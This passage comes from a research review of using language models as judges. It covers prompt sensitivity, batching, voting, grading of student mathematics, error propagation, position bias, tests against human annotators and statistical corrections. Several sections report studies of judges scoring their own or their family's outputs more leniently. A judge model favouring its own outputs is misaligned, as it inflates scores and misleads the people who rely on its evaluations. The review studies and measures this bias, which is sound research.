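Peng and colleagues then tested three common ways of running a judge, using six models and a fifth of the benchmark. That leaves about 170 coding cases, of which perhaps 30 fail their criterion. One extra mistake on a failing case can move a judge's coding score by one or two points, so only large differences in that score are informative.

**Prompt wording.** On coding logs, a strict prompt that told the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5 27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5. A flexible prompt, which allowed equivalent wording, lowered both by more than 5 points. The researchers conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording. But the strict prompt also lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six judges on coding logs, by 9.2 points, so strong judges need the same testing.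 On research reports, no prompt changed any score by more than 4 points.

Checking several criteria in one call (batching) saves money, and in the RAND study the stronger judges did slightly better that way. Results on RuVerBench's research reports were roughly consistent with this, as batches of two to four criteria changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. Batching was much more harmful on coding logs, where Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with just two criteria per call and every judge lost accuracy with four or five, often more than 20 points.

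Peng and colleagues attribute this drop to the judge having to make several decisions about evidence scattered through a long log. Its size suggests something else may have gone wrong too. GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five criteria per call, which would take it from about 81 to below the 50 expected from guessing. A judge that accepted everything would score 50, and so would one whose replies were all unreadable, because the researchers replaced unreadable verdicts with random ones.

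Taking the majority of several votes from the same judge helped a little, by at most 1.2 points on research reports. On coding logs, five votes improved DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points, and most judges gained little from further votes.

GPT-OSS-120B got worse with more votes and was down 3.6 points with nine. On about a fifth of the coding cases, it was wrong more often than right. On those cases, its verdicts were correct 10.5% of the time with one vote and 4.4% with five. Voting made these mistakes more consistent, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

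### Grading students' mathematics

Most tests of judges use answers written by models, but *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 224 handwritten answers from high school exams, covering 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. Each judge received the problem, a transcription of the student's work, and a reference solution with the points for each step. For comparison, models of varying ability wrote another 224 answers in the manner of students, and the same experts graded both sets.

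| Judge | Student answers: exact score | Student answers: off by 2 or more | Model answers: exact score | Model answers: off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

A second person regraded 50 of the student answers without seeing the original scores. The two scores matched 82% of the time and never differed by 2 points or more. The rubric was therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently, but the judges still applied it badly.

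An exact match is a demanding standard, because one wrong decision usually changes the total. If a solution has six scoring steps and a judge is right about each one 90% of the time, it gets all six right only 53% of the time. A person who is right about each step 97% of the time gets all six right 83% of the time. The gap between people and judges may therefore be much smaller on individual steps than in the table.

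Mao and colleagues attribute the difference between student and model answers to the variety of students' mistakes, which are harder for a language model to predict than the few kinds of error that models tend to make. Transcription may also contribute, because only the students' answers were handwritten and had to go through text recognition and correction by a model. The researchers removed answers where they thought transcription could affect the grade.

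Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least 2 points on 64 student answers. In 26 of these, the disagreement was over how severely to penalize a mistake, and the model often gave partial credit for work after a calculation error when the rubric allowed none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as an unproved condition. In the other 18, it misinterpreted skipped steps or unusual layouts.

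Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Asking the judge to verify its work first lowered exact matches from 37.7% to 35.3%, and a voting system raised them only to 38.8%. Even with two graded answers to the same problem as examples, the two best judges stayed below 40%. The evidence comes from only fourteen problems, but an evaluator who has tested a judge just on model-written answers shouldn't assume that it can grade human-written ones.

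### When errors cancel and when they accumulate

A rubric score adds up many verdicts, so the effect of a judge's mistakes depends on their direction. Suppose all criteria have equal weight and an answer truly meets a share s of them. The judge wrongly accepts an unmet criterion with probability a and wrongly rejects a met one with probability b. The expected score is then

$$E[\text{score}] = s(1-b) + (1-s)a = a + (1-a-b)\,s$$

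The table applies this to three judges and three answers.

| True score | Errors both ways (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | Lenient (a = 0.2, b = 0) | Strict (a = 0, b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 92% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 20% | 26% | 36% | 16% |

Errors cancel completely only when the judge wrongly accepts as many criteria as it wrongly rejects. If the judge misjudges met and unmet criteria at the same rate, its errors cancel for an answer that meets half of them. It scores better answers too low, because they have more met criteria to wrongly reject, and worse answers too high. All three judges narrow the gap between the best and worst answers from 70 points to 56.

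Chance also makes scores vary, typically by about 7 points for a single answer judged on 20 criteria with a 10% error rate. Averaging over 100 answers reduces this variation to 0.7 points but doesn't reduce the shifts in the table. Such one-sided errors are common. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, for example, judges marked learner essays lower than people did.

Errors accumulate fastest when an answer has to meet every criterion. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria, a perfect answer fails a ten-item checklist 40% of the time.

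The three answers are in the right order in every column of the table. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with real judges. The benchmark has 649 questions on Chinese law and 12,337 criteria written by legal experts, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The main judge, Qwen3.6 27B, agreed with individual experts on 79.4% of verdicts (kappa 0.59). The researchers then had three other models judge all 18 systems on the benchmark. The table shows five of the systems.

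| System tested | Qwen3.6 27B as judge | GLM-5.1 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.2% | 73.2% | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 75.1% | 73.6% | 66.4% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59.5% | 55.7% | 46.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.4% | 53.1% | 46.6% | 54.7% |

Each alternative judge reversed the ranking of only one or two of the 153 pairs of systems, but scores changed by up to 13 points. With a pass mark of 70%, Kimi K2.6 would fail when judging itself and pass under the other three judges.

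However, the four judges may make the same mistakes, and Chen and colleagues compared the main judge's ranking with the experts' for only six systems. On average, the judge put 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the experts did, which means it disagreed with them on one or two of the 15 pairs.

### Self-preference

The formula preserves rankings only if the judge has the same error rates for every model. A judge that is more lenient towards its own answers breaks this condition. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models for this leniency in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Each model wrote answers and judged the answers of all 12.

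They considered only criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge marked them as met:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge accepts}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it accepts}}$$

In one test, GPT-5's answers broke 32 instructions, and when GPT-5 judged those answers, it wrongly accepted 7 of the 32 failures, or 21.9%. Its average for unrelated models' answers was 14.9%, so the ratio is 21.9/14.9, or 1.47. A judge that is equally lenient towards all models has a ratio of about 1. With only 32 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

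That test used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two as statistically significant. A judge can also have a ratio near 1 because it accepts almost every failure. Gemma 3 4B wrongly accepted 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04. Its overall accuracy was still 89%, because most answers had followed their instructions.

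In LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, each criterion was a hidden test, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass it. GPT-5 wrongly judged that its own programs would pass 128 of the 337 tests they failed. This error rate of 38.0% was 20 times the average of 1.9% for unrelated models.

The effect on GPT-5's total score was much smaller than that ratio suggests. Across 5,685 tests, the 128 errors added about 2.3 percentage points to its score, while similar errors added about 0.4 points to the average unrelated model's. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and a very accurate judge can have a very large ratio because it makes so few mistakes about other models.

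One possible explanation is that GPT-5's few failures were subtle enough to fool any judge. To check this, the researchers compared only programs that judges in general had found about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups where it had made errors about its own work, but GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group.

Such matching can't rule out repeated mistakes. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote a program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges the program, which would distort the score as much as favouritism would. The researchers also asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This fits favouritism better, although the judges may simply recognise programs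 that follow their usual reasoning.

Reasoning didn't remove the bias. On IFEval, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from the default to high improved its accuracy from 84% to 92% and increased its ratio from 0.98 to 1.63.

### The effect on HealthBench scores

HealthBench's criteria leave more room for interpretation. Pombal and colleagues had no human verdicts for these answers, so they used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the reference. For each judge, they calculated the difference between its score and the reference score for each model, then subtracted that judge's average difference across all models.

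Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher than the reference did, and scored its larger relative, Gemma 3 12B, 8.5 points higher. Preference for its own family is a better explanation than ordinary leniency. Leniency raises weak models' scores most, yet Gemma 3 4B gave only 1.6 extra points to Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model.

GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than the reference did, enough to change the order of closely matched models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an unrelated judge, also scored it 1.9 points above the reference, so some of the 4.6 may reflect real quality that the reference missed. But the reference included a vote from GPT-5's own family, and removing that vote raised GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench from 1.54 to 1.67.

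Self-preference wasn't universal, as five of the 12 judges had ratios below 1 on HealthBench. Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of 0.71, judged its own outputs markedly more harshly than those of other models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, although the estimates for these topics are imprecise. It was also slightly stronger on criteria that describe faults.

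### Judging formats and committees

Pombal and colleagues compared four judging formats on IFEval, using open-weight judges and the same criteria in each. Self-preference was by far the strongest in pairwise comparison, perhaps because the judge sees its own answer next to another model's. The biases were smaller and similar when judges checked criteria one at a time, checked them all in one call or gave a single overall score. Checking criteria one at a time was slightly worse than checking them together, so using separate calls to avoid a halo effect or cope with long logs probably won't reduce self-preference as well.

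A committee of five judges, one from each family, helped more. It decided by majority vote, and the researchers calculated the same ratio for its verdicts on each member's answers.

| Whose programs (LiveCodeBench) | That model as sole judge | Committee of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
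| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The committee was still four times as likely to accept GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges must have made the same mistake each time. The judges also agreed more often than expected by chance on tests that every model's program had failed. The correct verdict on those tests was always "fail", so the extra agreement could only come from accepting the same failures. On IFEval, the committee's improvements were too small to be statistically significant.

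### The order of options and criteria

When a judge scores one answer at a time, the order of the answers can't bias it, but it can still favor a score because of where that score appears in the list of options. Autorubric shuffles the options to counter this bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured it by treating the choice among five described scores as a multiple-choice question.

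To separate the effect of position from that of the score, they showed each rubric with its scores in ten orders, the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Every score then appeared twice in every position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time.

The six open-weight judges were biased in different directions. When rating news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost unbiased. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

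For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine, which suggests that two options are not always safest. But the researchers made the shorter scales by deleting descriptions from longer ones, so a middling answer may have had no suitable option, leaving the judge more easily influenced by position.

When the judge rated several criteria in one call, moving a criterion to a different place in the list also changed its average score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.8 points on a 5-point scale, for Qwen3.5 9B.

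The remedy is to judge each answer several times with the options in different orders and average the scores. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. Three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. The balanced set correlated significantly better with human ratings than ten repeats of the usual order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges with a strong bias. Some of the gain probably came from averaging varied scores. Changing the order varied the scores, but repeating the same prompt gave almost the same score each time because the judges ran at a temperature of zero.

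When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same prompt, using the usual order of options and averaging over a balanced set of orders produced different top answers on 15–41% of prompts. The top answer changed on 21–38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias. Many of these changes may be broken ties, since a single order gives whole-number scores and an average gives finer ones. Autorubric shuffles the options once per answer, which spreads the bias evenly over a large test but can still skew individual scores.

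## When judge scores can stand in for human ratings

A judge that misapplies some criteria can still be useful, and researchers disagree about when its scores can replace human ratings. Some think a judge can replace human raters once it has passed a statistical test against them. Others collect a small number of human ratings and use them to correct the judge's scores on everything else. Critics reply that both approaches assume the human ratings are valid, when they may not measure what the researchers want to know.

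### Testing a judge against human annotators

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. A figure such as 68% agreement with the majority doesn't settle whether a judge is good enough, because individual people also disagree with the majority. The test therefore compares the judge with each person in turn:

1. At least three people label a set of items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels them too.
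2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they check whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε, which reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
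5. They repeat this for every person and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge agrees better with the other raters on 20 of 100 items, the excluded person does so on 25, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 75% and the person 80%. The judge passes the test with a margin of 0.2 (t = −2.2) but not with a margin of 0.1 (t = −0.7). A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the margin sets how much worse. The test allows the largest margin when a judge replaces experts, because experts cost more.

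Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them, and adding four graded examples to the prompt raised that to nine. No model passed on MT-Bench, the source of the well-known 85% agreement figure, but that test had only 120 items and about two annotators per item, so "the remaining people" usually meant one person. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models struggled with shape features such as asymmetry.

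The test requires the same people to label a shared set of items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all three creators of the original test, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the substitution reduces agreement by no more than a tenth of the existing disagreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall as low as 0.56.

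They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason first, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95, but they chose and tested the prompts on the same items, so that figure is probably too high. Success depended mostly on the task. Every judge passed at labelling restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. People agreed almost perfectly on that dataset (0.90), and substituting the best judge lowered agreement to 0.61.

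One dataset, of small photographs, also had known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate annotators, though the correct label for a photograph is far easier to define than the quality of an answer.

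Passing the test is weak evidence for a judge when people barely agree with one another. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that level, which makes the test less useful because comparing AI outputs is one of the main uses of model judges.

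*AltRA-Test* replaces only one of three human labels, so a pass does not by itself justify replacing all three, which many evaluators want to do. Replacing all three is riskier because a single judge can repeat the same mistake on every item, whereas different people's mistakes partly cancel out. Neither test checks whether the judge favours one of the models in a later comparison, so a judge with strong self-preference could pass on neutral material and still distort a leaderboard.

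### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct the judge's average score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The formula needs the judge's sensitivity, q₁, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, which is the share of incorrect answers it rejects.

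If θ is the true accuracy, the expected raw score p follows the same formula as the rubric scores in the previous section, with correct answers in place of met criteria:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a raw score of 0.66 means that the model being judged has an accuracy of (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36/0.6 = 0.60.

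The same judge also understates progress. Its raw score is 0.3 + 0.6θ, so if the model's true accuracy θ improves from 60% to 70%, the raw score rises only from 66% to 72%. The raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the two rates from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. This adds uncertainty. For n test answers and a calibration set with m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

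$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The first term shrinks as the judge grades more answers, which is inexpensive, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. A weak judge makes the denominator smaller, which makes all three terms larger. Here the denominator is 0.36, so dividing by it makes the variance 2.8 times as large.

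Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 calibration labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. That example is unusually favourable because the raw score is 30%, which is what this judge would give if every answer were wrong. The corrected score is therefore 0, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. For a raw score of 66%, the formula implies that 200 labels give an interval for the corrected score from about 51% to 69%, even with unlimited test answers. Narrowing that interval to 10 points takes about 590 labels.

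Choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to include in the calibration set can reduce the number of labels needed. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot sample of about ten of each, then collect more of whichever type contributes more to the uncertainty. This helps most when the raw score is very high or very low. In the 66% example, the best split is close to even and saves only about 25 of the 590 labels.

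The correction removed nearly all of the bias from the win rates of six models in a test on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes used for calibration. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

### When human labels alone are better

An evaluator with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and use the share of those answers that people marked as correct. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than that share. Even in the best case, where half of the answers are correct, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.85 on both. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

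Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It estimates the judge's average score minus the human average on the calibration set, rather than two error rates, and subtracts that difference from the judge's score on the test set. If people accept 120 of 200 calibration answers and the judge accepts 132, the judge's acceptance rate is 6 points too high, so a raw test score of 66% becomes 60%.

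A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and uses the judge only to adjust it:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\left(\bar{J}_{\text{test}} - \bar{J}_{\text{cal}}\right)$$

Ȳ is the human average, J̄ is the judge's average, and λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones, and is 0.64 in the running example. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so in large samples PPI++ does no worse than human labels alone.

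Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction when the calibration answers are a random sample of the same material as the test answers. Their formulas give the following numbers for the judge in the example, with a true accuracy of 60% and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | Human labels needed for an interval 10 points wide |
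|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 590 |
| Human labels only | 370 |
| PPI | 270 |
| PPI++ | 230 |

For this judge, the correction is worse than having no judge at all, while PPI++ saves nearly 40% of the labels.

### When the calibration data differ from the test data

The sensitivity and specificity correction has an advantage over PPI when the calibration set is older or easier than the test set. It depends only on the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers, while PPI also depends on how many of each the calibration set contains.

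Lee and colleagues simulated this with the same judge, fixing the test set's true accuracy at 50% and varying the calibration set's from 25% to 75%. Their correction stayed unbiased throughout, but PPI did not. When the calibration set's accuracy is 25%, the judge overestimates accuracy by 20 points on that set but by only 10 points on the test set, so PPI estimates the test set's accuracy at 40%. When the calibration set's accuracy is 75%, PPI's estimate is 60%.

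Their simulation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets, which is doubtful if the test answers come from a stronger model whose mistakes are harder to spot. Self-preference also breaks this assumption. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 30% of most models' incorrect answers but 50% of those from its own family. A model from that family with a true accuracy of 60% gets a raw score of 74%, and a correction based on the other models' answers lowers it only to 73%.

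The safest design is to draw the calibration answers at random from the test set, separately for each model, and then use PPI++. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops a similar design, in which the judge rates everything and people rate a subsample. It includes a method for planning how many human and judge ratings a study needs, and recommends collecting more human ratings for the types of evaluation where the judge predicts them poorly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between parts of the test set.

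### Why a judge can at most double the value of human labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

How much judge verdicts help depends on their correlation ρ with the human ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, the variance of the PPI++ estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from human labels alone, so each human label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. In the running example, ρ² is 0.385, so each label is worth 1.63. For each label to be worth two, ρ² would have to reach 0.5.

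The ceiling is easiest to see with yes/no questions. Suppose the judge answers each question itself and marks the model's answer as correct if the two match. Its verdict is then correct exactly when its own answer is correct. If the judge is no better than the model at answering the questions, its verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's answers.

Let u be the model's error rate, and assume the model is right more than half of the time. The judge's verdicts are most informative if it makes as few mistakes as this allows, a share u, and if all of them are rejections of correct answers. It then rejects every incorrect answer and an equal number of correct ones, so only half of its rejections are justified. In this best case,

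$$\rho^2 = \frac{1-2u}{2(1-u)}$$

which is always below one half. For a model that is right 90% of the time, ρ² is 0.44 and 100 human labels are worth 180. If the judge's mistakes are instead split evenly between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting, 100 labels are worth only 125. Dorner and colleagues also found in their experiments that real savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

The limit matters most for new models that are better than any available judge. It doesn't apply when a strong judge grades a weaker model, or when judging is much easier than answering, as when the judge has a reference answer. Someone still has to produce the reference answers, but evaluators can reuse them for every model they test.

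A judge can also be better than the model and still contribute little. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, tested whether adding GPT-4o mini's verdicts to 200 human-labelled samples improved its estimates. The judge wrongly accepted so many answers that even large numbers of its verdicts couldn't replace a modest number of human labels. By the formula for ρ², if the judge in the running example wrongly accepted 70% of incorrect answers instead of 30%, 200 human labels combined with its verdicts would be only as informative as about 214 human labels alone.

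### Modelling the judge's biases

These methods correct an average without explaining the errors behind it. *Skewed Score* (2025), a statistical framework from UK AISI, estimates several causes of error at once with Bayesian regression. A simple version for accept-or-reject verdicts could look like this:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = \text{model} + \text{grader} + \text{self-preference} + \beta\cdot\text{length} + \text{item}$$

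The model term represents the quality of the tested model, and the grader term represents how lenient each human or language-model grader is. The self-preference term applies only when a judge grades its own answers, β measures the effect of length, and the item term accounts for differences in question difficulty. The regression gives a range of plausible values for each term, so an evaluator can see whether an apparent bias is large or its estimate is merely uncertain. A hierarchical version estimates related graders or items together, which makes the estimates more stable when there is little data on each.

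This framework could help when error rates differ between models, which a single sensitivity and specificity can't capture. It still needs human grades for comparison, because if every grader is a model and all of them prefer longer answers, the regression can't show whether the longer answers are better. The framework's examples use simulated data, so they show only that the method works when the assumed causes are the real ones. UK AISI provides the code in HiBayes, an open-source package.

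### The validity critique

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted model judges before establishing what the judges' scores measure. They question four common assumptions: that judges are good proxies for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap.

Their objection to the first assumption also applies to the tests and corrections above. Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. This is good evidence only if the human ratings are valid. Reviews of human evaluation have found vague instructions, undefined criteria and raters who understood a criterion differently from the researchers. Unclear criteria can even make a judge look better, because high uncertainty among human raters can inflate the judge's correlation with them.

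Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a set of rated news summaries that many studies use to test judges. SummEval's human raters saw five summaries together and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5, following a written definition. Chehbouni and colleagues compared this procedure with those of three later studies of model judges. Only one study gave the judge the original definition, and it added a confusing reference to "disfluency", a term for interruptions in speech. Another wrote its own definition and used a scale from 1 to 3. The third gave no definition and asked for either a choice between two summaries or a score from 1 to 10. All three reported how well their judges matched the same human ratings, although the judges were doing different tasks from the raters.

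They also cite evidence that judges substitute their own interpretation of a criterion for the one in the prompt and confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. Chen and colleagues' experiment in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* is consistent with this. Judges noticed when an edit made a scientific claim cover more cases, but largely missed edits that made the claim more certain.

A more capable judge doesn't fix a badly defined criterion. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a factuality judge in a study of AI agents working in teams. The study was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, so it could count an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as the agent's own falsehood. Three capable judges produced the same problem when their labels were scored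 in the original way. Because such reports were more common in one of the study's conditions, the error biased the comparison between conditions.

Supporters of correction can reply that a mismatch like this one shows up as a high error rate if people label a calibration set using the right definition. But this check fails if the labellers use the same faulty definition, and an average error rate can hide a mismatch that affects one condition more than another.

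Another reply is that much of the critique also applies to human evaluation. If people's fluency ratings don't measure fluency, replacing the model judge with people won't solve the problem. This is a fair defence of using judges in place of human raters, but it doesn't justify the conclusions researchers draw from either set of ratings. *LLJ Cards* (2026) offers guiding questions for people who use model judges. It draws on a social science framework that separates a broad concept, such as helpfulness, from the specific definition a study adopts, the procedure that measures it and the resulting scores. An evaluator who writes down all four can see where a judge's instructions depart from the definition.

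### When people legitimately disagree

Most corrections assume that each item has one right label. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people don't disagree, or that a fixed procedure has already settled their disagreements. For example, if three of five raters find a joke offensive, majority vote records it as offensive, and a judge that labels it harmless counts as wrong.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines cases where more than one rating is correct, either because the item is ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. It finds that how researchers handle these cases affects which judge looks best and what they conclude about the models being tested. One cause is that raters may have to choose a single label even when they consider two defensible. They may then pick either, and the data don't distinguish that choice from a firm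 opinion.

Tests of whether a judge can replace human annotators can also favour the majority. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators with different views. A judge that followed the large group usually passed, while one that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated. The researchers suggest running the test separately within each group if the labels include that information. They also offer a stricter version, which fails a judge that makes the labels much more consistent than people's own. Greater consistency helps an evaluator who wants one score per answer, but it hides the differences between people from an evaluator who wants to know how each group would react.

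### Evidence from an interpretive task

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, tested a judge on a task where literal accuracy is not enough. Five models wrote one sentence about each of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers, explaining what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences through Amazon's evaluation service. Trained raters scored 60 of the sentences, with three raters for each.

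The judge's average scores ranked the five models roughly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.60, but with so few models the agreement could easily be chance (p = 0.28). GPT-5.1 came first with the human raters and third with the judge. The judge gave 59 of the 60 sentences the maximum score for coherence, so that score was no help in comparing individual sentences.

In one of the largest disagreements between the judge and human raters, a speaker said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave this sentence 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge's faithfulness score was equivalent to 2 because the sentence added something the speaker hadn't explicitly stated. In another, the excerpt included the words "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator.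 The judge gave that sentence the maximum score, while people gave it 2.22.

Han and colleagues conclude that judges are useful for eliminating weak models and that people should then compare the rest. Their evidence is thin. The judge and the human raters agreed on the bottom two models, but two random rankings of five models would agree on the bottom two one time in ten. One of those two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, a fault that is easy to detect.

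The study is better evidence about the scoring criteria than about judges in general. Amazon's faithfulness metric penalises information that isn't in the source, which makes sense for a factual summary but not for an interpretation. A newer judge with a rubric that rewards reasonable inference might do better, but the study didn't include one.

### Trusting a single verdict

Correcting an average does not correct the individual verdicts. In the running example, the corrected accuracy of 60% is right on average, but about 18% of the judge's acceptances and about 18% of its rejections are still wrong. These errors matter if each verdict has consequences, such as determining a student's grade or blocking an answer.

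Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate which verdicts of a panel are most likely to be wrong, without using human labels. Their risk score, SCUR, combines three warning signs:

- The panel's combined preference is close to 50/50.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't match what the other judges' verdicts would predict.
- The verdict changes when the answers swap places or the rubric's wording changes.

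The table shows how often the panel's majority vote was wrong on five benchmarks, both for all items and for the half with the lowest risk. The last column uses only a simpler measure of risk, how close the judges' average probability is to 50%.

| Benchmark | All items | Lowest-risk half, SCUR | Lowest-risk half, simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
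| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |

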